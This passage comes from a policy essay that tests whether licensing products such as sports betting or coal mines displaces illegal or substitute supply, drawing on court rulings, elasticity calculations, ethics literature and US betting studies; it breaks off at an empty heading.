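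The authority also argues that some gambling shouldn't move to licensed sites at all, such as gambling by people who have excluded themselves or by criminals laundering money. A licensed casino that won back self-excluded gamblers by ignoring the register would raise the channelisation rate but defeat the purpose of licensing. For these players, the regulator has to make unlicensed sites harder to reach. Sweden could do more of this. The authority estimates that about two-thirds of unlicensed gambling by Swedes takes place on sites that the law doesn't treat as illegal, because they don't target Sweden. After it banned companies in 2023 and 2024, traffic from Sweden to their sites fell by about 40 percent on average, though it warns that the data are limited. BOS also wants tougher action. Its deputy secretary general said he was surprised that the government still hadn't proposed legislation,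 according to SBC News' *Sweden's channelisation rate falls as black market users cite better incentives*.

### Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Before a product is legal, its opponents benefit from a low estimate of the illegal market and its supporters from a high one, which makes prohibition look futile and the potential tax revenue attractive. Once licensing begins, licensed companies also benefit from a high estimate, because it strengthens the case for lighter rules, lower taxes and action against unlicensed rivals. BOS, ATG and the American Gaming Association all represent licensed businesses.

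Regulators also have an interest in the result. Sweden's government uses the channelisation rate in its budget bill to judge whether the state has control of the gambling market, so a high figure reflects well on the authority that calculates it. This interest can affect the estimate without anyone cheating, because every method requires judgement calls, such as how to treat "I don't know" answers, and people tend to examine inconvenient assumptions more closely than convenient ones. The Swedish authority makes its choices easier to check by publishing its reasoning, including reasons to distrust its own results.

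Some estimates, such as the old American range of $80 billion to $380 billion a year for illegal sports betting, are too vague to help either side. Suppose legal bookmakers would take $150 billion in bets. If the illegal market is worth $80 billion, the displacement share would be only 53 percent even if every illegal bet moved. If it is worth $380 billion, the share could be 100 percent. Legal betting that was 60 percent as harmful as illegal betting would certainly fail the break-even test in the first case but could pass comfortably in the second.

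### Setting a usable baseline

A regulator can get a baseline good enough for the break-even test in three steps.

1. **Use two independent methods and publish both results.** A survey and a traffic count qualify, but two traffic counts don't, since they can miss the same sites. If the methods disagree, the decision should be tested against each result, because there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel out in an average. Some markets offer fewer methods: an open-weight AI model running on its user's own computer, for example, generates no visits to count.

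2. **Give absolute amounts as well as shares, in the same unit.** On the official rates, unlicensed turnover in Sweden rose from about SEK 3.2 billion in 2024 to 3.6 billion in 2025, while licensed turnover rose too. Units need care because gambling figures may refer to total stakes or to what companies keep. ATG puts the unlicensed market at SEK 60–120 billion by the first measure and 3.6–7.3 billion by the second. Anyone who compared the larger figures with licensed companies' net turnover would conclude that most Swedish gambling was unlicensed.

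3. **Forecast outside supply under refusal, before making the decision.** Last year's figure isn't enough if the market is growing or enforcement is about to change. Countries that have refused can help. Norway reserves most gambling for two providers, Norsk Tipping and Norsk Rikstoto, and its regulator expects their already high level of channelisation to stay flat, according to Lotteritilsynet's *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026). Norway still offers its players a legal product, however, so it shows what happens when a state refuses private companies, not when it refuses gambling altogether.

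Sweden's annual reports cover the first two steps but not the third. They estimate how much gambling remains outside the licensed market, but not how much there would have been if Sweden had never issued licences to private companies. Taking the official rate as correct, licensed gambling had a displacement share of about 34 percent in 2025 if that amount would have been SEK 10 billion, and about 88 percent if it would have been SEK 20 billion.

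## Testing whether refusal would change anything

A regulator can survey today's outside market, but it has to predict how that market would respond to a refusal. Courts have examined such predictions in two fields. European judges have ruled on when a state may expand legal gambling to shrink illegal gambling. Judges in the United States, Australia and England have ruled on whether officials may discount a coal mine's emissions because other mines would supply the same coal anyway.

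### Controlled expansion of gambling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decides how far national governments may restrict trade in services. Its main ruling on this question, *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), concerned a Dutch law that allowed only one licensee for each type of game. De Lotto, a non-profit foundation, held the sports betting licence. Ladbrokes, a bookmaker with a British licence, took bets from Dutch residents online and by telephone. De Lotto sued, and a Dutch court ordered Ladbrokes to block those customers.

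The Netherlands said its monopoly was meant to curb addiction and prevent fraud. But De Lotto was free to advertise and introduce new games, and the Dutch supreme court wondered whether a state that allowed this could claim to be limiting gambling.

The CJEU replied that it could, relying on *Placanica*, a betting case it had decided in 2007. A state may pursue a policy of "controlled expansion", in which legal gambling grows in order to draw players away from illegal operators. Licensed companies then have to be attractive as well as reliable, which may require a wide range of games and a certain amount of advertising. Whether Dutch policy fitted this description was for the Dutch courts to decide, by answering four questions:

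1. Is illegal gambling a significant problem? De Lotto said that demand had risen noticeably, particularly for illegal games, and the CJEU held that this would count if it were true.
2. Would more legal gambling help to solve the problem? The new games and advertising must aim to steer people's existing wish to gamble into legal channels.
3. Is the expansion limited enough to be compatible with curbing addiction? The evidence here included a 2004 letter in which the Dutch justice minister asked licensees to restrict their advertising severely.
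4. Is revenue the real motive? A state may spend gambling money on good causes, but if it encourages people to gamble mainly to raise that money, it can't defend its monopoly as a protection against addiction.

Together, these questions cover outside supply, displacement and added use, but the CJEU set no thresholds and didn't ask how harmful a legal bet is compared with an illegal one. In the Market A example, a court could reasonably find that the illegal market was significant and that licensing had helped by taking 40 units of use from it. The court would then have to decide whether 260 units of added use were too many, and the CJEU offered no way to weigh them against the 40 units displaced.

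The question about revenue matters because a state's motive helps predict what it will do next. A treasury that relies on gambling revenue loses money when people gamble less, so its promise to keep the expansion under control is less credible. Licensing can still reduce harm, even if the state wants the money.

In April 2026 the court considered a state that had refused. In case C-440/23, a player in Germany had lost money on online slot machines and lottery betting between 2019 and 2021. The two companies that ran the games had Maltese licences, but Germany prohibited both kinds of game at the time. According to the CJEU's *Online games of chance* (2026), a press release on the judgment, EU law allowed the prohibition. Neither considerable demand from players nor the Maltese licence was enough to show that the ban was inappropriate. Germany's switch to a system of prior approval in July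 2021 did not undermine the earlier ban, since such a change can be part of a controlled expansion.

EU law therefore allows a state to respond to illegal supply by expanding legal supply, but doesn't require it to. This also seems right on the evidence, because strong demand suggests that some people will look for an outside supplier, but doesn't establish how many will find one or how many others would start playing if the game were legal.

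The 2026 ruling also shows how a refusal can shrink the outside market. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't stop players from suing to recover their lost stakes. A company that may have to refund its losing customers has less reason to serve a country where it has no licence. In the Dutch case, the CJEU called the order against Ladbrokes indispensable, because without it unlicensed companies could have carried on as before. Supporters of approval who say that people will get the product anyway should state how much enforcement they are assuming.

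### Coal that someone else would supply

Coal is a simpler test of the claim that refusal changes nothing, because buyers can often replace one mine's coal with another's. According to this claim, known as market substitution, if one supplier is refused, another will supply the same amount. Critics call it the drug dealer's defence.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit considered four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the lives of two mines producing about a fifth of America's coal. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 percent of American emissions in 2008. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases out federal land, concluded that refusing the leases would not change emissions because other mines would meet the demand.

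The court rejected this conclusion as unsupported and irrational. BLM had no evidence that other mines could replace 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. It also contradicted itself by saying that coal from this region had won customers because it was cheap and that replacements would cost more, yet assuming that the higher cost wouldn't lead anyone to burn less coal. BLM relied on government forecasts in which demand for coal kept growing. But one of those forecasts included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030, and in that scenario the country used 16 percent less of it. BLM wrongly treated growing demand as unaffected by price, when coal use can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been if coal were cheaper.

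The ruling did little to stop the mining. The court left the leases in force and sent the analysis back to the Bureau of Land Management (BLM). Work was under way on three of the four tracts when BLM published a draft of its new analysis, *Wright Area Coal Leasing 10th Circuit Court Remand Environmental Assessment* (2018). This time BLM gave figures, which showed that American mines could have produced about 201 million tons more than they did in 2008, while the two Wyoming mines produced 186 million. BLM argued that other mines could have replaced that coal if they had ten years' notice.

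These figures answer only part of the court's objection. Some of the spare capacity was presumably at the two mines, and the rest may have been idle because it was expensive to use. BLM also reported a newer forecast in which high coal costs reduced coal's share of electricity in 2035 from 43.8 to 41.0 percent, an effect it called slight. Total electricity generation was also a little lower in that scenario, so electricity from coal fell by more than 7 percent.

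In the 2019 case *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*, a company wanted to open a coal mine in New South Wales. Its expert predicted that if Australia didn't supply the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The judge, Brian Preston, rejected this argument. He said nobody could be certain of it, since those countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines too. The company had also offered no evidence about how prices and competing supplies would respond. Preston refused the mine mainly because of its effects on the landscape and the local community, so the outcome didn't depend on this point.

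Preston's objection about evidence is stronger than his objection about certainty. A regulator can rarely be certain what other suppliers will do, and an 80 percent chance that another supplier would step in still matters to the decision. His suggestion that other countries might follow Australia is plausible, but that prediction needs evidence as much as the company's does.

The most detailed version of the substitution claim comes from England. Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, reviewed the government's decision to permit a coal mine at Whitehaven. West Cumbria Mining planned to extract 60 million tonnes of coking coal, which is used to make steel. An expert for the mine's opponents estimated that burning it would release about 220 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The company said this would add nothing to world emissions, because steelmakers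 would buy Whitehaven coal instead of more expensive American coal, and a similar amount of American coal would stay in the ground.

The opponents replied that extra coal would lower the price of coal and steel, and so increase demand. WCM had three answers:

- Demand for steel determines how much coking coal steelmakers buy, whatever the coal costs.
- Many expensive American mines start and stop production as demand changes, so they would cut back when Whitehaven opened.
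- Whitehaven was too small to affect world prices.

The planning inspector accepted that Whitehaven coal would replace American coal "to some extent", and the minister broadly agreed. Burges Salmon's *Climate change litigation* says the minister apparently thought he didn't need to decide whether the replacement would be perfect. Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission* reports that the court found his approach inconsistent and irrational. Holgate quashed the permission on this and several other grounds. By then a new government had stopped defending the decision, leaving only WCM to defend it.

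Replacing other coal "to some extent" wasn't good enough. WCM had promised to offset 1.85 million tonnes of emissions from operating the mine, but if just 1 percent of its coal failed to replace other coal, burning that 1 percent would add 2.2 million tonnes. WCM also hadn't shown that the American coal would stay in the ground. The mines might have sold it elsewhere in the world, and DLA Piper's *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Levelling Up* (2024) says nobody had assessed that possibility. It concludes that the standard of proof for substitution is very high and perhaps impossible to meet.

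### Why some Australian courts let the claim stand

Other Australian courts have been more tolerant. In a case about the Alpha coal mine, Queensland's Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that a decision-maker could lawfully rely on substitution, and the High Court of Australia declined to hear an appeal. More recently, an environmental group challenged the federal environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, over plans to extend two mines in New South Wales, Mount Pleasant and Narrabri. Plibersek accepted that climate change was damaging places such as the Great Barrier Reef, but found that the mines would not meet the legal test of being a "substantial cause" of the damage.

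She gave two reasons, which *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc v Minister for the Environment* (Federal Court of Australia, 2024) describes. The information before her did not show that the mines would cause any net increase in world emissions, and even if they did, the increase would be very small. Mount Pleasant's coal would account for about 0.042 percent of annual world emissions and would warm the planet by about 0.00024°C over the life of the project.

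At the first hearing, the minister's lawyer argued that other mines could meet the demand for coal. The judge replied that on this reasoning "we just keep on approving coal mines", according to hearing notes published by Living Wonders, the claimants' campaign. He nevertheless dismissed the case in October 2023, and three appeal judges dismissed an appeal in May 2024. The High Court of Australia refused permission for another appeal later that year, in *Environment Council of Central Queensland Inc. v Minister for the Environment* (2024). It noted that the appeal judges hadn't decided what the law meant by a substantial cause.

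None of these judges found that other mines would replace the coal. They were reviewing whether Plibersek had acted lawfully, and the first judge declined to admit a report by the claimants' energy economist. The results across countries also depended on who had to produce the evidence. BLM and WCM lost because they had asserted that all the coal would be replaced and couldn't show it. Plibersek won partly because she had asked whether the opponents' information demonstrated a net increase. When good evidence is scarce, whoever has to supply it tends to lose, so a regulator should decide openly at the start who that will be. The oversight argument is a reason for approval, which suggests that the applicant should have to supply the evidence.

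### Calculating how much supply comes back

If a regulator refuses a supplier, the product becomes scarcer and its price rises. The higher price leads other suppliers to produce more and buyers to use less. The more strongly those suppliers respond relative to buyers, the more of the refused supply they replace.

Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which suppliers increase their output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases, written here as a positive number. Suppose the regulator refuses a quantity q in a market of total size Q, and that q is small compared with Q. The price rises by a proportion p until extra output and reduced purchases together fill the gap:

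q = (S × p × Q) + (D × p × Q)

The part that other suppliers replace is S × p × Q. Dividing it by q gives:

replacement share = S / (S + D)

The forecast that the Tenth Circuit quoted gives a rough value for D. A 52 percent higher price went with 16 percent lower use, and 16/52 is about 0.3. In the forecast's low-cost scenario, a 29 percent lower price went with 7 percent higher use, which gives about 0.24. Supply elasticity varies widely between markets, so the value of 1.2 used here is an illustration.

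Suppose a regulator refuses a mine that would produce 10 million tonnes a year in a market of 1,000 million. The price rises by about 0.67 percent. In response, other mines produce 8 million tonnes more and buyers use 2 million tonnes less. The replacement share is 1.2/1.5, or 80 percent.

This share is also the displacement share from the break-even test. If other mines would produce 8 million tonnes more after a refusal, then approving the mine displaces those 8 million tonnes and adds the other 2 million to total coal use. A mine whose coal is as polluting as its rivals' has a harm ratio of 1, so it can at best break even on emissions. The Conversation reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has argued that the replacement coal would be dirtier and that refusal would therefore raise emissions. With a displacement share of 80 percent, refusal would raise emissions only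 if the replacement coal polluted over 25 percent more per tonne.

WCM could make a similar argument, since it complained that the American mines had done nothing comparable to reduce their operating emissions. Suppose that those mines emit as much as Whitehaven would have without mitigation, about 8.2 million tonnes, and that Whitehaven's offsets work perfectly. The harm ratio is then 220/228.2, so approval lowers emissions only if the displacement share is above 96 percent. Even if the American mines emitted twice as much, the threshold would be 93 percent.

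Whether a share of 96 percent is realistic depends on the elasticity of demand. If it is 0.3, supply elasticity would have to be above 8. But if steelmakers really do buy nearly the same amount at any price, so that demand elasticity is only 0.05, a supply elasticity of about 1.3 would be enough. WCM's claims about steelmakers and American mines were therefore relevant, and good evidence for them might have established nearly full replacement.

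The claim that the mine was too small to affect prices was irrelevant, because the formula for the replacement share doesn't include the mine's size. A mine a tenth as large as the one in the example would change the price by a tenth as much, and refusing it would reduce coal use by 0.2 million tonnes, still 20 percent of its output. Even a tiny change in price matters because it affects every buyer in the market.

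The table shows how the replacement share varies.

| Situation | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers can't expand for years | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| The example above | 1.2 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Buyers hardly respond to price | 1.2 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Many new suppliers with the same costs | 15 | 0.3 | 98% |

Replacement is nearly complete in the last two situations. Street drug dealing is an example of the last one because, according to The Conversation, the work needs little skill and pays better than the minimum wage, so someone soon replaces a dealer who has been arrested. Coal mines have different costs, and the next mine to expand usually needs a higher price than the one that was refused, so the drug dealer's defence is a weaker economic argument for mining companies than for drug dealers.

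Other suppliers can usually replace more of the withheld supply if they have years to build. In coal, however, long-run replacement has become harder because most large banks and insurers now refuse to support new projects. For AI models that anyone can download, supply elasticity jumps from zero to very high when a comparable model appears, because copies cost almost nothing. How soon that happens depends on how many developers could build such a model.

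Refusal can have a large effect even when other suppliers would replace most of the lost output. If other mines had replaced 80 percent of the coal from the Wyoming leases, refusal would still have prevented about 76 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, minus the emissions from replacement fuels. This figure is rough because the formula works best for small changes, and these mines produced a fifth of the country's coal.

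The formula also assumes that buyers regard the products as interchangeable and that approval affects use only through the price. Neither assumption holds for gambling, because bettors may prefer a site because it is legal, and advertising can attract people who had never thought of betting. In such markets, approval may increase use much more than a calculation based on price would suggest.

### The ethics of "it makes no difference"

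Philosophers have also asked whether it matters morally if refusal would change nothing. The best-known discussion is Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of Glover's examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and says that if he turned it down, someone else would take it.

Glover distinguished this excuse from another, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that second excuse with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits could escape blame this way, and proposed that each is responsible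 for a fraction of the total harm, even if that fraction is too small to notice.

This is a good reply to WCM's point about prices and to Plibersek's point about percentages. A mine that adds 0.042 percent to world emissions does 0.042 percent of the harm, which may be a lot when the total is enormous. Plibersek still had a legal defence, because the legal test was whether the mine was a substantial cause, and a small cause may not qualify.

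The excuse that someone else will do it is harder to answer, because if someone else would, the total harm is the same either way. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences and accepted that the excuse can be good if it is true. But he warned that people who use it often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others. He contrasted his approach with a principle he took from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that even someone who cannot keep a lie out of the world can refuse to be the one who brings it in.

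Bernard Williams had defended something closer to that principle in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons. If George turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. By a simple count of consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this count left out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does, and the fact that George would have to act against the convictions his life is built on.

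Derek Parfit instead asked what people do together in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter has made a difference, since he would have died anyway. But it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it alone changes nothing.

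In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan questioned whether acts of this kind change nothing. A shop may reorder chickens only when it has sold a full crate. Most purchases then have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, but one in every crateful triggers an order for a whole crate. A buyer who doesn't know whether theirs is that purchase should expect an average effect of about one chicken. Critics reply that real supply chains have waste and spare stock, so the chance of triggering an order may be much lower. The elasticity calculation addresses the same problem for a whole market and usually gives an effect between zero and the full amount.

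### Is a regulator in the same position as a seller?

Parfit's argument applies especially to a regulator, which can often decide for all the applicants together. Suppose that ten companies apply to sell a product, that any nine of them could meet all the demand, and that there are no other suppliers. Refusing any one company would not reduce the supply, as each could truthfully point out, but refusing all ten would end it. If the regulator considers the applications one at a time, each time assuming that the other nine companies will supply the product, it will approve every one, which was the Australian judge's worry about coal mines.

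Much like a seller, a regulator controls only its own part of the supply, and foreign suppliers may fill the gap if it refuses. Its refusal might influence them by example, as Preston hoped, but another government might equally see it as a chance to attract the industry.

Williams's argument applies less well to a regulator. George can choose to stay unemployed for the sake of his principles, and he and his family bear most of the consequences. When a regulator refuses a licence just to avoid complicity, the consequences fall on other people, such as smokers who would have switched to a safer product. Still, there are some things most people wouldn't want a state to authorise even if doing so reduced harm. For example, few people would support licensing torturers, even if unlicensed torturers were more brutal.

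Preston seems to have had a principle of this kind in mind when he added that an unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because another mine might cause the same one. That is persuasive if the impact is unacceptable in itself. But if it is unacceptable only because of the damage it adds, the regulator needs to know whether that damage would happen anyway.

Someone who argues that "it will happen anyway" because an identical product will replace the refused one must also accept that approval doesn't reduce harm. WCM's claim of perfect substitution, if true, would have removed an objection to the mine without providing a reason to build it. WCM's case for building it was mainly the economic benefits to the area.

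## Estimating what approval replaces and what it adds: US sports betting

American states have legalised sports betting one after another since 2018, so researchers can compare states that had legalised it with states that had not. Few other cases allow such a direct test of whether approval replaces illegal activity or adds to it.

### The federal law and its fall

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act (PASPA), a 1992 federal law, kept most states from legalising sports betting. It allowed the Attorney General and the sports leagues to sue any state that tried, but it did not make betting a federal crime, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). Nevada kept its casino betting, and three other states kept sports lotteries or pools. New Jersey had one year to legalise sports betting in Atlantic City but did not.

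Two decades later, in 2012, New Jersey reversed its position and passed a law authorising sports betting, but the leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried repealing its own bans for casinos and racetracks, and lost again in the lower courts. The Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in May 2018 and struck down PASPA, because Congress may not tell state legislatures which laws to pass. According to Howe's *Opinion analysis*, Congress could still regulate sports betting itself, but if it chose not to, each state could decide.

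PASPA created no new crime, so the years before 2018 show what happens under a fairly weak refusal to allow sports betting, not what a determined campaign against illegal bookmakers would have achieved.

Supporters of legalization expected it to "critically weaken illegal sports betting operations", as Justice Samuel Alito wrote in the ruling (quoted in The New Republic's *The Sports-Betting Crisis Is the Supreme Court’s Fault*). A commentary in Fortune (2018) predicted the ruling would take billions of dollars away from organized crime, and cited an estimate that Americans bet over $150 billion illegally each year. Howe wrote that most estimates went up to $100 billion. By May 2026, 39 states and Washington, D.C., had legalized sports betting in some form, according to *Written Testimony of Bill Miller* (Miller, 2026). Miller runs the American Gaming Association (AGA), the trade group for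 casinos and sports betting companies.

### How much legal betting grew

*Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used spending records from more than 80 million bank and card accounts to track deposits at 13 online sportsbooks. In early 2018, people in states that would later legalise mobile betting deposited an average of $1.21 a quarter, and people in the other states deposited $0.89. By early 2025, the averages were $87.76 and $13.30. Deposits had risen by $86.55 in the legal states and $12.41 in the others, so a crude estimate of the effect of legalisation is the difference, about $74 a quarter. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that deposits in the two groups would have risen by the same amount if no state had legalised betting.

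Goss and Mangrum's full estimate uses only counties more than 60 miles from any legal state for comparison, and averages over the quarters since each state legalized betting. By this estimate, deposits rose by $46 per person per quarter, from $2.50, and total spending at the sportsbooks rose roughly tenfold. The share of people who made a deposit in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 0.6 percent.

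Deposits were still growing three years after legalization. The average deposit per bettor has been fairly level since 2022, so most of the later growth has come from more people betting, according to the New York Fed's research summary, *Sports Betting Is Everywhere, Especially on Credit Reports* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026).

*Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) followed about 230,000 households as 25 states and Washington, D.C., launched online betting. It found a smaller rise, about $25 a quarter per household, perhaps partly because its data end in September 2023, when many markets were young. The lowest-betting third of bettors deposited an average of $1.39 a quarter, and the highest-betting third deposited $299. The average for all bettors was $102, so the top third must have supplied about 98 percent of deposits.

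### Savings and debt

Baker and colleagues also found that households put about $53 less per quarter into investment accounts after legalization, a drop of 14 percent. Households with low savings increased their credit card balances by $368 more than other households did and overdrew their bank accounts more often.

Two research teams looked for financial trouble in credit reports. One of them, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), started from a sample of about 7 million adults in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*. Three to four years after a state legalised online betting, people were 25 to 30 percent more likely to file for bankruptcy than before, and the amount of debt held by collection agencies had risen by about 8 percent. They estimate that online betting causes roughly 30,000 additional bankruptcies a year.

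Goss and Mangrum, who used a different sample of credit reports, found that the share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 10.7 percent. Borrowers under 40 accounted for most of the rise. In that group, the share behind on a credit card rose by one percentage point.

Goss and Mangrum found no increase in bankruptcies, which seems to contradict Hollenbeck and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Hollenbeck and colleagues measured new filings, which about 7 in 10,000 people made each quarter before legalization. Goss and Mangrum counted everyone with a bankruptcy on their credit report, about 3 percent of people, and a rise in new filings would take years to change that total much. Hollenbeck and colleagues' bankruptcy finding is also probably less certain than it looks, because they calculated their margins of error as if each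 county were a separate experiment, although all the counties in a state legalized betting together. The teams also disagree about credit cards, since Hollenbeck and colleagues found slightly fewer missed payments after online betting became legal. They suggest that banks had protected themselves by cutting credit limits.

The increase of 0.3 percentage points is an average across everyone, and most people never bet. Goss and Mangrum divide it by the 3.1 percent of people who took up betting and get an increase of 10 percentage points among new bettors, which would roughly double their risk of falling behind. This is probably too high, because the 3.1 percent may leave out many new bettors who don't make a deposit every quarter. Surveys they cite found that 10 to 15 percent of adults had bet online in the past year. The same division gives an implausible increase of 41 points among new bettors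 in counties just across the border from a legal state, where 0.44 percent of people took up betting and delinquency rose by 0.18 points. That rise isn't statistically significant, so chance may explain much of it.

Taylor, McCarthy and Wilbur (2024) studied problem betting by comparing each legal state with a weighted average of states that hadn't legalised. According to Goss and Mangrum, Taylor and colleagues found more irresponsible betting, mainly among people with lower incomes. Hollenbeck and colleagues report that they also found a significant rise in calls to gambling helplines after states legalised online betting, but no clear evidence about suicides. The rise in calls could partly reflect better advertising of the helplines, which legal states often fund from betting taxes.

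### The bets that are missing from the data

None of these studies measured illegal betting. Credit reports contain no information about betting. Goss and Mangrum tracked 13 named sportsbooks and Baker and colleagues tracked 11, so both miss bets with offshore sites and cash bookmakers. A man who moved $500 a month from his bookmaker to FanDuel would look like a new bettor in their data. The tenfold rise is therefore a rise in legal betting, and in principle all of it could be betting that people previously did illegally. Baker and colleagues assume that households bet very little before legalization, but their data show this only for the platforms they tracked.

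Their findings about savings still suggest that little of the money deposited with legal sportsbooks came from illegal bookmakers. If people had only redirected money from illegal bookmakers to legal ones, they would have had as much left to invest as before, but Baker and colleagues estimate that each dollar deposited with a sportsbook reduced investment by just under a dollar. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on men betting more than women, and it could be wrong if men's investing changed for other reasons at the same time. The main comparison also shows investment falling by twice as much as betting rose, so something besides the deposits must explain part of the fall. Baker and colleagues found that spending on restaurants, cable television and other entertainment rose too.

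Credit reports get around the missing data because they record people's debts regardless of who took their bets. If legalization had mainly moved existing bettors to safer suppliers, delinquency in legal states should have stayed level or fallen compared with other states, but it rose. For this one kind of harm, the comparison directly estimates the difference in total harm between approval and refusal, which the break-even formula is meant to calculate. The estimate could be wrong because debts to illegal bookmakers don't appear on credit reports. Someone who used to owe his bookmaker $2,000 and now owes it to a card company would look worse off, even though his total debt is the same.

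Legal sportsbooks may also take customers from other legal gambling. Coombs and colleagues (2026) found that lottery revenue fell 10 to 13 percent. Baker and colleagues found no such effect, but their records leave out most lottery tickets bought in shops, so Coombs and colleagues' result deserves more weight. That result means some sports betting replaced other gambling, but it doesn't help the oversight argument much, since states already ran the lotteries.

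### The industry's estimates of illegal betting

The AGA is the main source of estimates of the illegal market. It estimated that Americans bet $63.8 billion with illegal sportsbooks and bookmakers in 2022. Front Office Sports' *Americans Place $63.8B in Illegal Sports Bets Each Year* reported that figure, along with $3.8 billion in lost revenue for legal sportsbooks. Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* gives the AGA's next estimate, for the year to June 2025.

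| | 2022 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal bets | $63.8 billion | $84 billion |
| Illegal revenue | $3.8 billion | $5 billion |
| Legal revenue | $6.8 billion | $16 billion |
| Illegal share of revenue | 36% | 24% |
| Illegal share of bets | 40% | 33% |

Illegal bookmakers took about $20 billion more in bets than three years earlier, but their share of the market fell because legal betting grew even faster. The falling share therefore doesn't show that legalization was driving them out of business. According to Legal Sports Report, the share of sports bettors who used only illegal suppliers dropped from 15 to 10 percent, while the share of all adults likely to bet illegally rose from 9.5 to 12.6 percent. More than a third of bettors used both kinds of supplier. In 2025, illegal betting was most common in the Northeast, where legal betting is widely available. Legal betting may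 therefore have introduced some people to betting who then also bet offshore, although regional differences in a survey this size could easily be due to chance.

The estimates rest largely on surveys, with 5,284 adults in the American Gaming Association's study for 2022 and 2,454 in the later one. The researchers adjusted reported spending using known revenue from legal markets. Britain's Gambling Commission decided against using surveys for the same purpose because people remember their gambling spending too poorly.

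Even the AGA's members don't agree with its figures. *‘Completely Made Up Numbers’* (Pempus, 2025) reports that the owner of Circa Sportsbook said at a licensing hearing in August 2025 that illegal suppliers took 75 percent of American sports bets. A month earlier, a lobbyist for Churchill Downs had put the offshore share of revenue at 74 percent. Both companies, like other licensed businesses, benefit from a large estimate of the illegal market. The AGA does too, but it also needs its estimate to show that legalization is working.

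### Applying the break-even formula

Legal sportsbooks took $172 billion in bets in the year to June 2025. If a dollar bet legally does half as much harm as a dollar bet illegally, those bets did as much harm as $86 billion of illegal betting. Adding the $84 billion that people still bet illegally gives a total of $170 billion. Legalization therefore reduced harm only if Americans would otherwise have bet more than $170 billion illegally, about twice what they bet illegally in 2025.

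| Illegal bets without legalization | Displaced bets | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|
| $84 billion | None | 0% |
| $100 billion | $16 billion | 9% |
| $150 billion | $66 billion | 38% |
| $170 billion | $86 billion | 50% |
| $256 billion | $172 billion | 100% |

The table also covers other assumptions about harm, because legalization passes whenever the harm ratio is below the displacement share. If illegal betting would have been $100 billion, for example, legalization passes only if a legal bet is less than 9 percent as harmful as an illegal one.

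The old estimates of illegal betting lead to opposite conclusions when used as the baseline. If illegal betting was $150 billion in 2018 and would have grown by just 2 percent a year, it would have reached about $172 billion by 2025, and legalization narrowly passes. If it was $100 billion, it would have had to grow by nearly 8 percent a year for legalization to pass. The highest estimates, $380 billion and $400 billion, seem to favor legalization strongly, but they would mean that all sports betting, legal and illegal, shrank to $256 billion just as betting apps spread across the country. It is much more likely that the old figures were too high or measured something different.

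The AGA's estimate for 2022 gives a more consistent comparison because the same firm produced both estimates. Illegal betting would have had to grow 39 percent a year from 2022 to reach $170 billion, but the AGA estimates growth of roughly 10 percent a year. However, most states had already legalised sports betting by 2022, so the comparison misses any bettors who switched before then.

An error in the size of today's illegal market doesn't change the break-even threshold. Even if illegal bookmakers take $450 billion a year, as Circa's owner's claim implies, legalization would still need to have displaced $86 billion to break even. The size of the illegal market doesn't establish that legalization shrank it. The AGA's total for legal bets may be slightly too high, since TechDash's *Commercial Gaming Revenue Hits $78.7 Billion in 2025* gives $167 billion for calendar 2025, but using that figure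 would lower the threshold by only about $3 billion.

The assumption that legal bets are half as harmful as illegal ones is generous to legalization in one respect. According to the AGA's figures, legal sportsbooks kept about 9.3 cents of each dollar bet, and illegal ones kept about 6 cents. If harm meant only bettors' losses, a legal bet would be about 50 percent more harmful than an illegal one, and legalization would increase harm even if every legal bet replaced an illegal one. The AGA's figure for illegal sportsbooks was also almost exactly 6 cents in 2022, so it may be an assumption carried over between studies. Still, any claim that legal bets are safer has to rely on protections such as age checks and self-exclusion, because the odds don't seem to be better.

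### What supporters can say in reply

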